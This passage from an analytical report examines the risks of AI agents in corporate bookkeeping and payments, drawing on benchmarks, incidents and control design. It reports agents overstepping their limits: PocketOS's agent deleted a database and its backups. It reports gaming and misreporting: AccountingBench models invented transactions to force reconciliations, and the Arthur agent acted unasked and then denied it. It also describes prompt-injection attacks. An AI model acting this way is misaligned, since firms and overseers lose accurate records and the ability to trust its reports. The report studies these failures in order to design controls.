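If this explanation is right, internal agents will often have more access than their tasks need, and customer-facing agents will have less excess access. The PocketOS case fits the prediction about internal agents. The agent ran into a credentials problem while working in a test environment and tried to fix it with an access token it had found. According to Techzine, the token was meant for a limited function but gave broad permissions over the company's systems at its cloud provider. IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) also lists excessive access among the design choices that made the damage possible.

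The trust explanation is based on one practitioner's opinion and the PocketOS incident. The incident is consistent with the explanation but doesn't show that trust in staff was the reason, since companies were issuing overly broad tokens long before AI agents. The comparison with customer-facing agents is untested. The blog states that most of the agent security incidents firms reported came through internal tools, but it gives no breakdown.

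### Agents that nobody approved, or approved for other reasons

Putting a chatbot on a company's website usually involves the web team, and often marketing and legal staff, but an analyst who wants an agent to sort supplier e-mails may need only a subscription and their own login. Sharma (2026), in *The AI risk that few organizations are governing*, writes that employees are deploying agents inside business functions, often where the wider firm cannot see them. DataRobot's *Shadow agents* warns that agents can be running across a firm's systems before its governance teams have a clear record of them.

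If this explains the difference, most of the agents missing from firms' inventories should be internal. Inventories are certainly incomplete, but no survey has reported which kind of agent is missing. The only support for this explanation is opinion from people with something to sell. Sharma is a senior executive at EY, which advises companies on AI, and DataRobot sells software for governing agents. The explanation is still quite plausible, because an agent that customers use is hard to hide from the rest of the company.

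Even an agent that goes through formal purchasing may not get a risk review. Sarthak Gupta, a data scientist at Amazon writing in a personal capacity for CFO.com, says that finance leaders talk about agents in terms of productivity and almost never discuss audit readiness. He bases this on conferences, vendor demonstrations and talks with finance and internal audit teams, so it too is a practitioner's opinion. A buyer who sees an agent as a way to save 20 hours a month will compare its price with the cost of those hours. The same buyer might ask different questions about the same product if they saw it as a system that proposes journal entries.

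Gupta contrasts this with banks, where 2011 Federal Reserve guidance effectively required a documented purpose, an independent validator and ongoing monitoring for any model behind an important decision. By his reasoning, banks should oversee internal agents better than other firms do. Grant Thornton's finding about banks' untested AI controls doesn't support this, though it is weak evidence either way.

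### Guardrail products that check text

A firm that buys a text filter for its chatbot can also apply it to its internal agents. It may then believe it has covered both, even though the filter doesn't check payments. If this is why internal agents have weaker limits, we would expect firms to have many text filters and few tools that check actions.

The evidence for this is thin. A guest post on the software company Docker's blog says that traditional tools can catch phone numbers and customer records leaving a firm but struggle with source code and strategy documents. The post is a practitioner's opinion about data leaks and doesn't cover transactions. Vendors also promote checks on actions. DataRobot's *How much guardrail does your AI agent need?* argues for stronger controls on agents with more access and authority. For agents that change financial records or commit funds, it recommends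 spending limits, human approval and an evaluation before each action.

A shortage of products is an especially weak explanation in finance, because ordinary accounting software can already hold a payment for approval. It is more plausible for coding and testing agents, whose users may rely on written instructions. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the PocketOS agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked it to. A token without permission to delete the database would have been much safer.

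### The case for lighter internal oversight

Guarding the customer-facing side first may also be sensible. Suppose a retailer has a chatbot that 100,000 strangers use each month and a reconciliation agent that six accountants use. Some of the strangers will try to trick the chatbot, most of its answers reach customers before any employee reads them, and the retailer may have to honor a wrong promise. The retailer knows the six accountants, who check the agent's matches before closing the month and can correct a bad entry by posting another. If both agents make mistakes equally often, the chatbot will probably do more damage, so it should get the tighter technical limits.

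The strongest defense of guarding the customer-facing side first is that internal agents carry less risk, and many practitioners accept some version of it. Information Security Buzz argues that internal agents can tolerate ambiguity, manual oversight and fast changes, whereas external ones need to be reliable and traceable at a much larger scale. DataRobot, which has an interest in selling more controls, says that a read-only internal agent creates far less exposure than one that can change important records. Some firms keep their agents internal for this reason. *Enterprises Contain AI Agents to Balance Risk, Reward* gives the example of the bank Axos, whose central team keeps its AI away from the outside world.

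A firm can justify fewer technical limits on an internal agent only while it knows the agent's users, staff review the agent's output, and staff can reverse its errors. All three conditions hold less often than it may seem.

Knowing the users helps only if they are honest and nobody else can influence the agent. Insiders committed all the frauds in the ACFE study, and 13% of the cases came from accounting departments. Outsiders can also influence an internal agent through the documents it reads, such as suppliers' invoices. In the EchoLeak attack of 2025, which tianpan.co describes, hidden instructions in an e-mail could make an AI assistant extract sensitive data without its user doing anything.

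Review fails when the agent acts before anyone looks, as at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds. It also fails when reviewers have too little time or knowledge, a problem many companies had before they used agents. In KPMG's study, the most common problem in closing the accounts was that managers' reviews were imprecise, late or poorly supervised. The companies in the study had all reported material weaknesses, so they were worse than average, but a firm still can't assume that a review works just because it appears in the procedures. This defense also depends heavily on how often reviewers miss agents' errors.

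Many ledger entries are easy to reverse, but a payment may be unrecoverable once a fraudster has withdrawn it. Backups normally make a deletion reversible, but the PocketOS agent deleted the database and the backups with a single command to the cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Investors may already have traded on the wrong figures by the time a company restates its published accounts.

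Staff also have to find an error before they can reverse it. The agent in the earlier example makes about 200 mistakes a month, so after a year there would be about 2,400 bad entries scattered among 120,000. Correcting one takes a minute or two, but finding them all could mean rechecking the whole year's work.

An agent can also stop meeting these conditions after the firm has approved it. A reconciliation agent might start by suggesting matches, then get permission to post them, and later be allowed to send refunds. Sharma warns that agents can accumulate permissions well beyond their intended scope. A firm that relies on this defense would need to recheck all three conditions each time it gives the agent a new permission.

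## What goes wrong when agents keep the books?

An agent's bad entries are hard to find because the ledger still balances with most of them in it. Double-entry bookkeeping records each transaction as a debit to one account and an equal credit to another, and the ledger balances as long as debits and credits match. They can match even when an entry uses the wrong account, falls in the wrong month or describes a purchase that never happened.

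### How a wrong entry reaches the published figures

Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Accounting*, a benchmark (a standard test for AI models), give the example of a fictional law firm closing its books for December. The firm had bills for $23,500 from contract attorneys who worked on one client's case. Under an addendum on cost recovery, these bills belonged in account 1300, an asset account for costs that the firm has advanced for its clients. The firm's books had them in account 5000, an expense account. An error like this can pass each routine check:

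1. The entry balances. The firm credits accounts payable with $23,500 either way, and only the debit is in the wrong place.
2. The bank reconciliation agrees. When the firm pays the bills, $23,500 leaves the bank whichever account took the debit.
3. The reconciliation of client advances agrees too. The separate ledger of advances and account 1300 both show zero, because both are missing the same item.
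4. The income statement shows $23,500 too much expense, and the balance sheet shows $23,500 too little in assets. Profit is too low this year and will probably be too high in the year the client repays.

Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 had to reconcile client advances and look for misclassified costs. It confirmed that both records showed zero, corrected the labels on $2,950 of other costs and concluded that the ledger needed no dollar adjustment. It had found the attorneys' bills but had not opened the addendum, and it took the zero balance as evidence that nothing was missing.

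An accounting entry can balance even when every amount in it is wrong. Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem (2026) tested the grading system for *Crypto Accounting Bench* by replacing every amount in correct entries with 999.99. The altered entries still balanced and passed every check except the one for material accounting errors. On most types of task, they earned 85% of the available marks.

### What APEX-Accounting tested

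Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers, built APEX-Accounting with Ramp, a finance software company that has its own accounting agent. Forty-two accounting experts with a median of 11 years' experience designed ten fictional companies, each frozen at a month-end close, with ledgers, spreadsheets and PDFs. They planted contradictions in the files for the agents to catch.

The July 2026 paper covers 160 tasks: 61 reconciliations, 45 tasks on schedules and accruals (such as costs a company owes but has not yet paid), 28 comparisons of actual results with budgets or earlier periods, and 26 data-entry tasks. The agent gets a short request, as an accountant would, and has to find the relevant files itself, an average of 7.5 per task.

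The experts solved every task and wrote criteria for grading it, an average of 13.7 per task. Each criterion is a single fact or judgment that an answer either contains or doesn't. In the law firm's task, one criterion requires the answer to state that the misclassified lines total $23,500. Another AI model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, grades the final answers, and it agreed with the majority of three human experts on 97.1% of 1,687 criteria.

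Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* reports results for nine models that attempted each of 160 tasks eight times. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the criteria on average, but it met all of a task's criteria in only 9.5% of attempts. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks (about four) fully right in all eight attempts. On 93 tasks, no model produced a fully correct answer in any attempt. However, on more than 95% of tasks, at least one model earned some credit.

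People seem to do much better than the models. As a quality check, independent experts solved 20 of the tasks from scratch, and their answers matched the official ones on 273 of 276 criteria. The sample was small and the check was not designed to compare people with models, but the result makes it unlikely that the models failed mainly because the tasks were unclear.

The scores still understate how agents would do on ordinary bookkeeping. The experts first wrote 599 tasks, but the best models scored so well that Benchek and colleagues kept only the companies with the hardest ones. Grading errors also affect full passes more than average scores. The AI judge wrongly failed 21 of the 820 criteria that answers had met. If these mistakes were random, a flawless answer to a task with ten criteria would miss a full pass about 23% of the time, and an agent that answered flawlessly eight times would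 get eight full passes only about 13% of the time. The mistakes probably cluster on a few ambiguous criteria, which would make the effect smaller, but the 2.6% score is probably still somewhat too low.

The models also tended to fail the same tasks repeatedly. Fable 5 solved 20.1% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts. If it had a 9.5% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would have solved about 55%. A firm that runs its agent twice and compares the results may therefore miss many errors. Using a different model for the second run may not catch them either. On one task that involved moving the cost of unfinished goods to finished goods, two of the top three models posted an incorrect cost difference taken from the same source.

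### Scores since July

Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* reports that the best average score had reached 71.5% by late November 2026. Models have probably improved since July, but the 15-point rise doesn't show by how much, because the leaderboard now uses 100 tasks instead of 160.

Mercor does not explain how the new set relates to the old one. The new tasks have slightly more criteria each, and the score averages four runs instead of three. The judge also penalizes answers that hedge across several possibilities, a rule the July paper doesn't mention. Small changes in wording could also affect scores. In September, Mercor (2026) reported that better task specifications had raised overall scores on a related benchmark for professional services. Mercor's descriptions of the accounting test also conflict. The leaderboard describes agents that work through a month-end close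 in many steps, whereas *Benchmarking methodology* lists a single-shot agent and includes audit workpapers and tax. Comparing the same model's scores on both sets of tasks would be a much better guide to progress than comparing the two records.

Mercor gives no percentage for whole tasks in the text of the new leaderboard, and writes only that the best models "fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try". So July's figures seem to be the newest published percentages for whole month-end tasks.

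Other accounting work shows a similar gap between partial and complete success. *FinancialAuditBench (2026)* tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on audit workpapers. The model earned 93.58% of the partial credit but fully passed only 54.69% of the tasks. The grading covered only selected parts of each workpaper, so it may have missed other errors.

| Benchmark | Work tested | Average partial credit | Tasks fully right |
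|---|---|---|---|
| Benchek and colleagues, July 2026 | Month-end bookkeeping, 160 tasks | 56.4% | 9.5% in a single attempt |
| Mercor, November 2026 | Month-end bookkeeping, 100 tasks | 71.5% | "A small share" |
| Khattab and colleagues, September 2026 | Single entries for crypto transactions, 118 tasks | 77.4% | 56.8% at least once in three attempts |
| *FinancialAuditBench*, September 2026 | Audit workpapers | 93.6% | 54.7% |

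These figures can't show which benchmark is harder, because the benchmarks measure success differently. In the crypto row, the two percentages also come from different models. But a firm that hears an agent is "93% accurate" should ask whether the agent got 93% of the details right or 93% of the finished jobs right.

### Right amounts in the wrong accounts

Benchek and colleagues classified the causes of failure in 74 low-scoring attempts by the three best models. Faulty reasoning was the main cause in 79% of Fable 5's failures, 75% of those by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% of Muse Spark's. None of the failures came from misusing the software. The models usually found the right documents and then drew the wrong conclusion from them. Fable 5, for example, treated a program director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of a restricted donation. In seven cases a model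 reached a correct conclusion and later dropped or contradicted it.

This sample is small and includes only poor attempts, so it may not describe the errors in answers that are nearly right. The company behind the paper also sells training data, so it has a commercial interest in the paper's conclusion that progress will come mainly from better models, including accounting-specific training. But two other benchmarks point to much the same weakness.

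Khattab and colleagues, at Entendre Finance, asked 12 models to reconstruct 118 journal entries that seven real organizations had posted for crypto transactions. Each model received the organization's full chart of accounts, which had a median of 569 accounts. In each model's best attempt out of three, the amounts were right 97.8% of the time, but the account carrying the main accounting decision was right only 56.3% of the time. Two identical receipts of a digital dollar could belong in different accounts, depending on which trading strategy had earned them. Models did best on fees, where the transaction largely determines the account, and worst on income, expenses and transfers between related companies.

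The answer key was what the organization had posted, which may not be the only acceptable treatment. Some of these "errors" therefore depart from a firm's habits without breaking any accounting standard. Even so, if an agent records web hosting as a cost of sales in May and as office software in June, the firm's gross margin will appear to improve when nothing has changed.

Better models have not solved this problem. *MBABench-2.0 (2026)*, which tests agents on building financial spreadsheets, found that Claude and GPT agents made far fewer construction mistakes than agents built on other models, but misread instructions and showed poor professional judgment about as often. So these two kinds of error caused a larger share of their failed attempts, 85% compared with 52% for the other agents. In one kind of misreading, agents paid employees a full month's salary twice a month.

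This is a problem for accounting controls, because software is much better at checking arithmetic than judgment. A program can easily reject an entry whose debits and credits differ, but current agents rarely produce one. It has trouble detecting when an agent records a bill in a valid account that is wrong for that bill.

### What happened when models closed a year of books

Each APEX-Accounting task starts from a fixed set of records, so a mistake in one task can't affect the next. AccountingBench, which the research team Penrose Labs published in July 2025, tested what happens when mistakes can carry over. Models including Claude 4 and Grok 4 closed a real software company's books month by month, using a year of its financial data, and Penrose compared their results with a human accountant's.

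The strongest models' balances were within 1% of the accountant's after the first month. Later they were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025). Lee writes in *AI In Accounting* that some weaker models could not close even one month. She adds that the models tended to slip back into cash-basis accounting, which records a cost when the company pays it. The company needed accrual accounting, which records a cost in the period it belongs to.

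Errors built up because each month's opening balances are the previous month's closing balances. In a Hacker News discussion mirrored on frontpage, a member of the Penrose team described a bank account whose opening balance differed from the bank statement by more than $100,000. Given such a gap, the models tended to either do nothing or make a first pass without removing duplicates, so the next month started from even worse figures.

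The models also invented entries to make the checks pass. Penrose had told them to reconcile their balances with outside records before moving on. Its report, as quoted in the same discussion, describes models getting past this check by "inventing false transactions" or by pulling in real but unrelated ones. One agent that could not explain a discrepancy wrote, "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference". The team had explicitly told the models not to do this. A team member said the instruction reduced the behavior at first, but the models eventually ignored it.

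Forcing a reconciliation is worse than reporting that the accounts don't reconcile. Suppose the ledger shows $4,000 more than the bank statement because the agent did not record a payment to a supplier. The accountant can see from the difference that something is wrong. If the agent invents a $4,000 repair bill to close the gap, the supplier payment is still unrecorded, the accounts now include a repair that never happened, and the accountant no longer sees a difference to investigate.

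Penrose wrote that a human accountant would never behave this way, but a commenter in the discussion replied that bookkeepers often do. Accountants call such an entry a plug. Firms can use similar defenses against people and agents. Accounting software can require every entry to refer to a bank line or document that no other entry has used, and someone other than the agent that posted the entries can approve the reconciliation. The first rule would block the invented repair bill, unless the agent can also create documents.

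AccountingBench is now mainly of historical interest. It covered one company and models more than a year old, and its chart showed the best of three runs for each model. Even a Penrose team member suggested, in a launch post mirrored on frontpage, that models might be able to replace people at this work after targeted training. There seems to be no published rerun with 2026 models, so it is unclear whether they still force reconciliations. APEX-Accounting can't settle this, because its judge sees only the final answer, not the steps that led to it.

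### How small error rates add up

Even a low error rate is a problem when one figure depends on many entries. Suppose a month's profit depends on 50 entries, and an agent has a 98% chance of getting each one right. The chance that all 50 are right is 0.98^50, or about 36%. At 99.9% per entry, it would be about 95%.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one entry doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. Real errors often come in clusters. An agent that charges annual software subscriptions to a single month may get a dozen entries wrong for the same reason, and make no mistakes in a month without subscriptions. If the average were still one wrong entry in 50, the errors would fall in fewer months, so more than 36% of months would have no errors. In the extreme case, where one misunderstanding makes either all 50 entries wrong or none, 98%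 of months would have no errors.

The APEX-Accounting results suggest that missed criteria cluster strongly within tasks. If Fable 5 had met each criterion independently 56.4% of the time, it would have fully solved a typical task with ten criteria about 0.3% of the time. It fully solved 9.5% of all tasks. Tasks with only a few criteria explain part of the difference, but probably not most of it.

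In AccountingBench, early errors also made later ones more likely. If 98% is the agent's chance of getting an entry right when all the earlier ones are right, 36% of months would still be error-free, but the other 64% would contain more errors than if errors were independent.

### Gains when accountants work with AI

The evidence from real accounting offices is more encouraging. Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT found that accountants who used generative AI supported more clients, closed the books faster and provided better service (Murray, 2025). According to Public Accountant, these accountants finished the monthly close 7.5 days sooner on average and moved 8.5% of their time, or about three and a half hours of a 40-hour week, from data entry to quality checks and communication with clients. Their ledgers also contained 12% more detail, with no drop in quality.

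Some of these gains may have other causes, since accountants who choose to use AI may also be better organized or have simpler clients. Choi and Xie also surveyed 277 accountants, who said AI improved the quality of their work, but people do not always judge their own work well. Still, the differences are large, and it would be surprising if AI caused none of them.

The benchmarks tested agents working alone, so they don't contradict this. If an agent drafts 50 entries and an accountant corrects the one wrong entry, the accountant may save hours even though the agent could not have closed the month alone. Both the time saved and the accuracy of the accounts depend on how reliably people notice wrong entries.

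Companies that tried to automate nearly all of the work have had less success. The bookkeeping company Bench raised $100 million, took on nearly 40,000 customers and then shut its platform in December 2024. Public Accountant attributes the shutdown to the company finding accounting too hard to automate. Newer companies say they have come much closer. According to a company claim in Fortune (2026), Mercor runs its finance department with three people and agents from the accounting software company Rillet, while its annual recurring revenue is passing $2 billion. This shows that a small team can run such a department with agents, but it is weak evidence that the agents are accurate, because we don't know how many entries those three people correct.

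### What these benchmarks leave out

In APEX-Accounting, nobody answers the agent's questions, compares its results with the budget or approves its large entries. Benchek and colleagues removed 24 tasks in which the agent was meant to refuse or ask for missing information, which accountants do all the time. They also gave every criterion equal weight, so missing a $2,950 labeling error could lower the score as much as missing a $23,500 asset, although auditors care mainly about material errors. For these reasons, a firm can't use a benchmark score to estimate how wrong its published accounts would be.

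Ordinary controls might catch many of the errors, depending on the type. Digits, which sells AI accounting software, tested 19 models on 17,792 real transactions in 2025. Public Accountant reported that none classified more than 70% correctly, and that Digits' own system, which blocks accounts outside the client's chart, did better. That control would not have helped the law firm, because account 5000 was valid. A comparison with the budget might have caught the $23,500 at a small firm, but probably not at one that spends millions on contract attorneys.

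Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reports on a test of 19 models on 101 accounting workflows by DualEntry, another accounting software vendor. The best model was 77.3% accurate. DualEntry's co-founder, Santiago Nestares, also argues for controls, saying that errors can quickly spread through financial reports without controls and validation in the accounting system. He is probably right, although DualEntry sells such a system. But software outside the model doesn't always help. When Benchek and colleagues ran eight of the models in a setup designed to resemble Ramp's accounting system, the average score rose by only 1.2 percentage points. That setup checked whether the agent was using its tools properly, but not whether an entry made accounting sense.

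Benchmarks can also make agents look better than they would be in practice. An APEX-Accounting task comes with all the documents needed to solve it and has one defensible answer. In real accounting work, an invoice may be missing, two managers may disagree about what a payment was for, or a supplier may be lying.

A firm could learn more by having an agent redo the books for a period that the firm's auditors have already examined, with the usual approvals and checks in place, and counting the errors that remain at the close. The test should cover several months in a row, because the best models in AccountingBench looked nearly as good as the accountant after the first month.

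## What goes wrong when agents can pay, approve or change supplier records?

Because a misdirected payment is hard to recover, firms split the work of paying a supplier so that nobody can do all of it alone. Suppose a furniture maker buys $18,400 of oak from a new supplier, Hartwell Timber. In a firm with enough staff, the work might divide like this:

| Step | Who does it | What the split can stop |
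|---|---|---|
| Create the supplier record | A records clerk, who calls Hartwell on an independently found number | A fictitious supplier or a fraudster's bank account |
| Order the oak | A buyer, with a manager's approval | A purchase the firm doesn't need |
| Receive the oak | The warehouse | Payment for oak that never arrived |
| Enter the invoice | An accounts payable clerk, who matches it to the order and the delivery | A wrong price or quantity, or a duplicate invoice |
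| Approve the invoice | The manager whose budget pays for it | A charge that matches the paperwork but makes no sense |
| Release the payment | The treasurer, who can't edit invoices or supplier records | A payment that skipped the earlier steps |
| Reconcile the bank account | An accountant who can't make payments | Nothing in advance, but it can reveal a payment with no approved invoice |

Supplier records need particular care because every later check can pass even when a record contains a fraudster's bank account. Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* recommends keeping the supplier list small, confirming that each supplier is real before adding it, and looking for suppliers that share a bank account.

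SoftCo's *The new face of AP fraud* describes a lawsuit in which a Quebec packaging manufacturer says it lost CA$203,664 to a forged e-mail. Eight days after the manufacturer's insurance broker sent it a real bill, an e-mail from a nearly identical address claimed that the broker had changed bank accounts. The manufacturer paid into that account and learned of the fraud more than a month later, when the broker called about the unpaid bill. The case involved no AI agent, but an agent that handles supplier e-mail would receive the same kind of message.

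Payment controls also miss ordinary mistakes. Bacudo (2026), in *Trustmi says USD $5 billion in payment errors detected*, reports that Trustmi, a payment-security vendor, found errors in $1 of every $48 across $240 billion of business payments. Duplicate invoices and payments made up about half of the affected value. The vendor counted errors that its own product stopped, and some of them might have been found without it. Still, the figures suggest that firms should compare a payment agent with a human process that also makes errors.

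### One agent with conflicting permissions

Oracle's *The Dawn of Touchless Finance Operations* says that once a transaction is approved, Oracle's agent prepares the documents and completes the transaction with the vendor or bank. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns about a riskier arrangement, in which one agent can create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments. Financial controls developed over decades can then end up under a single identity.

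Suppose the furniture maker has such an agent and receives a forged e-mail saying that Hartwell has changed banks. The agent treats this as a routine request and updates the supplier record. It then checks Hartwell's genuine invoice against the order and the delivery. The invoice matches both, because the oak arrived and the price is right, so the agent approves it and sends $18,400 to the fraudster.

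This can happen without anyone inside the firm being dishonest. When several people handle the payment, the forged e-mail has to get past a clerk, who should call Hartwell, and perhaps a treasurer, who might notice the new account. If one agent does everything and wrongly concludes that the e-mail is genuine, that conclusion becomes part of the input for each later step.

### Several agents behind one account

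Dividing the work between two agents doesn't help if they share a system account. Suppose one agent enters invoices, another approves them, and both log in as AP-AGENT. The accounting software enforces segregation of duties by comparing account names, so it blocks the second agent from approving the first agent's invoices. The quickest fix is to exempt AP-AGENT from the rule, but then the software would also let the first agent approve its own invoices, because it can't distinguish the two agents.

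The shared account must also have every permission that either agent needs, so each agent has more access than its job requires. If money goes missing, the log shows only that AP-AGENT changed the bank details and approved the payment, not which agent took each action. SSON's *AI Agents*, an article for people who run shared back-office services, says auditors should be able to find out which agent acted, what system and data it touched, and whether the action needed approval. It also says that 90% of agents have excessive permissions, but gives no source for the figure.

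### Separate agents that each follow the rules

In an example from PwC, each agent stays within its permissions but the company still loses money. A technology company has separate agents for sales, accounting, purchasing and personnel, each in its own software. When a deal closes, the accounting agent records the revenue before all the costs of outside services are visible. The purchasing agent buys those services, and the personnel agent raises the salesperson's commission. After nine months, an internal audit finds 87 deals on which the commission exceeded the profit margin. PwC doesn't name the company, and the story reads more like an illustration than a documented case.

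The same thing could happen with the Hartwell invoice. A records agent can update bank details, an invoice agent can match invoices, and a payment agent can pay approved ones. Each has its own account, and none has conflicting permissions. But the firm requires someone to confirm a new bank account before the first payment to it, and each agent proceeds as if this has already happened.

A warning can also weaken as agents pass work along. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with made-up office tasks in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. A reviewing agent correctly found that an action lacked a required approval, a model wrote a handoff note, and another agent acted on the note without seeing the full policy. The acting agent took the forbidden action 54% of the time after a normal handoff, but never when the note kept the original stop condition. In one example, the note still mentioned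 the missing approval but called it a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline.

In another test, Sun and colleagues restored the complete stop condition to damaged notes, and forbidden actions fell from 85% to zero. These rates probably overstate the problem in real firms, because the acting agents followed a policy that did not treat caveats alone as a reason to stop. The result still supports passing "do not pay until someone confirms the account" to the next agent as a fixed field in the software rather than as part of a summary.

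### Why two agents on one model are not independent

The share of all payments that are wrong and still get approved is the preparer's error rate multiplied by the approver's chance of missing those errors. Suppose a preparer gets 500 of 10,000 monthly invoices wrong, or 5%. An independent approver who misses 10% of those errors lets through 50 invoices, or 0.5% of the total. If the approver instead runs on the same model as the preparer and repeats 80% of its mistakes, it lets through 400 invoices, or 4% of the total, even if it catches the other errors.

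A firm could easily mistake the bad approver for the good one. If it tests the approver with planted errors that the model wouldn't make, the approver might catch 90% of them. The firm would then multiply 5% by the 10% missed and expect an error rate of 0.5%, when the real rate would be eight times that.

The 80% is an assumption, but experiments do find that agents' failures overlap a lot. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested pairs of agents on retail and finance tasks, including applying refund policies and checking transaction limits. Fixed code graded the results. In the main same-model test, which had 6,000 tasks, one agent failed 39.4% of the time and the other 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of tasks. Both failed on 36.3%, which was 90% of the tasks that at least one of them failed.

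In that test, the second agent worked from the first agent's output, so some failures may have passed from the first to the second. But the overlap was still about 83% in a setup where the agents couldn't see each other's work. These were small models with high failure rates, and the second agent did its own task rather than reviewing the first agent's work. The exact percentages therefore may not apply to a payment approver running on a leading model.

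Using a different model helps somewhat. When Bhardwaj and colleagues replaced the second agent's model with one from another company, the overlap fell from 90% to 79%. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that mixing model families lowers the correlation but doesn't eliminate the errors the models share.

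A reviewer's ability may matter as much as its independence. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that one model had written. Two reviews by that same model found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a leading model from another company raised the share to 56.7%, but two reviews by the leading model did about as well. A cheaper model from a third company reviewed no better than the original model.

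AI reviewers may also be more lenient with their own model's work. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), a benchmark of office work, three of five AI judges caught 24 to 33 percentage points fewer of their own model's failures than of other models' failures. The comparison used the other judges' results on the same work to account for some models' failures being harder to spot. Judges caught 82% of failed work with at least four faults, but 32% of failed work with a single fault. An invoice whose only error is one wrong digit in the bank account number would be in the single-fault group.

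Not every study finds that the choice of model matters. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) found no clear difference in serious errors when a larger model from another company replaced a checker that ran on the agent's own model. The study could have missed a real effect, because the plausible range ran from 10 points fewer errors to 6 points more.

How many errors a checker catches seems to depend heavily on what it can see. *VADE* (2026) used a second agent to redo financial and legal analyses from the evidence without seeing the original answers, and it found many defects even though it ran on the same model. When an inspector on that model saw both the evidence and the original analysis, it still found most of the numerical errors but missed 7 of 12 conclusions that went beyond the evidence. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer of briefs on company accounts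 caught a third of the planted errors when it could look up one line of the original statement, and all of them when it could look up nine.

A specific checklist helps too. In *CoworkerBench*, GPT-6.2 Astra agreed with the official judge on 178 of 180 pieces of work when it had the list of checks, but only 70% of the time without it. An approving agent should therefore work out the correct payment from the order, delivery record and contract before it sees the proposed amount. If every document came from the fraudster, a phone call to Hartwell would still be needed to reveal a false bank account, because Hartwell has information that neither agent has.

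### Near misses and known losses

The best public accounts of payment agents going wrong are near misses. Ellen Choi, who runs the accounting consultancy Edgefield Group, describes one in Accounting Today's *Rogue agents* (August 2026). An agent monitoring her company's sales of AI courses mistook a customer's unusual but legitimate pattern of purchases for duplicates. It recommended refunding them and staged thousands of dollars of real revenue for reversal. The agent had read-only access and Choi didn't approve the refund, so the customer never received it.

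In response, Choi had the agent adopt a general rule to check several independent sources before recommending anything consequential, and to suggest a confirmation e-mail by default. The rule may well help, but the mistake was harmless because the agent had read-only access.

Aaron Harris, chief technology officer of the accounting software company Sage, describes a similar mistake in the same article. His experimental agent, Arthur, kept a spreadsheet of accounts for a fictional company. When Arthur received two invoices from one supplier with the same date and amount, it decided they were duplicates and deleted one without asking. Harris thought the suspicion was reasonable but that the agent shouldn't have acted alone. Arthur, which also had access to Harris's inbox, rescheduled a real delivery without telling him and then denied it. Firms can't rely on an agent's own account of what it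 did, so they need logs from the systems it uses.

Both agents were looking for duplicates, which accounted for about half the value of the errors in Trustmi's data, so firms have good reason to want agents that look for them. But Choi's and Harris's experiences suggest that the agent should mark a suspected duplicate and leave the payment or record alone until someone has checked with the supplier or customer.

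Hidden instructions like those in the EchoLeak attack can also trigger payments. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*, an incident entry based on research by the security company Zscaler, reports that attackers hid instructions in web pages and caused agents to make unauthorized payments. The entry is an AI-generated summary and lists consumers as the people affected, so it isn't evidence of a corporate loss.

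Very few confirmed corporate losses from payments by AI agents are public. The better-known incidents, like the one at PocketOS, involve outages and deleted data. *AI agents behaving badly*, from the British accountants' institute ICAEW, recounts a Financial Times report that an AI coding agent disrupted an Amazon cost-tracking system for 13 hours. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, which is an error in permissions.

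Some losses may never become public. A company that pays an invoice twice can often recover the money quietly, and it may record a payment to a false bank account as ordinary fraud. Many firms may also have avoided the risk so far. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Make Cross-Border Payments Faster* (2026) suggests that the near-term opportunity for multinational finance teams may be to automate manual preparation without giving AI authority to move money.

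### Separate accounts and narrow access

The remedy for shared accounts is to give every agent its own. *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) recommends giving each running copy of an agent a permanent identifier, a registered purpose and a named person who remains responsible for it. The accounting software can then apply its usual rule that whoever enters an invoice can't approve it. This takes staff time, because someone has to create each account, review its permissions and close it when the firm retires the agent.

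Each account should have only the access its task requires. SSON gives the example of a finance assistant that can look up an invoice's status but can't change payment records. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes a maximum set of permissions for each role, a smaller set for each task, and a ban on dangerous combinations of permissions, even when each is legitimate by itself. For the furniture maker, the ban would prevent any one account from being able to both edit supplier records and release payments.

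These permissions are hard to get right the first time. *Dynamic Capability Scoping* tested its rules on 600 invented tasks and found 46 violations of the role limits. Repeated revisions reduced this to 3, but they changed the tasks as well as the rules, so a firm with real tasks might not do as well. If permissions are too narrow, the agent stops halfway and hands the job back to a person. If this happens often, staff will want to give it broader access again.

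### Transaction limits and approval outside the agent's reach

A transaction limit reduces the damage from each mistake but not the number of mistakes. With a cap of $1,000 per payment, the 400 wrong payments in the earlier example could still cost up to $400,000 in a month. An agent could also get around the cap by splitting the $18,400 invoice into 19 payments. Firms also need limits on the total per supplier and per day.

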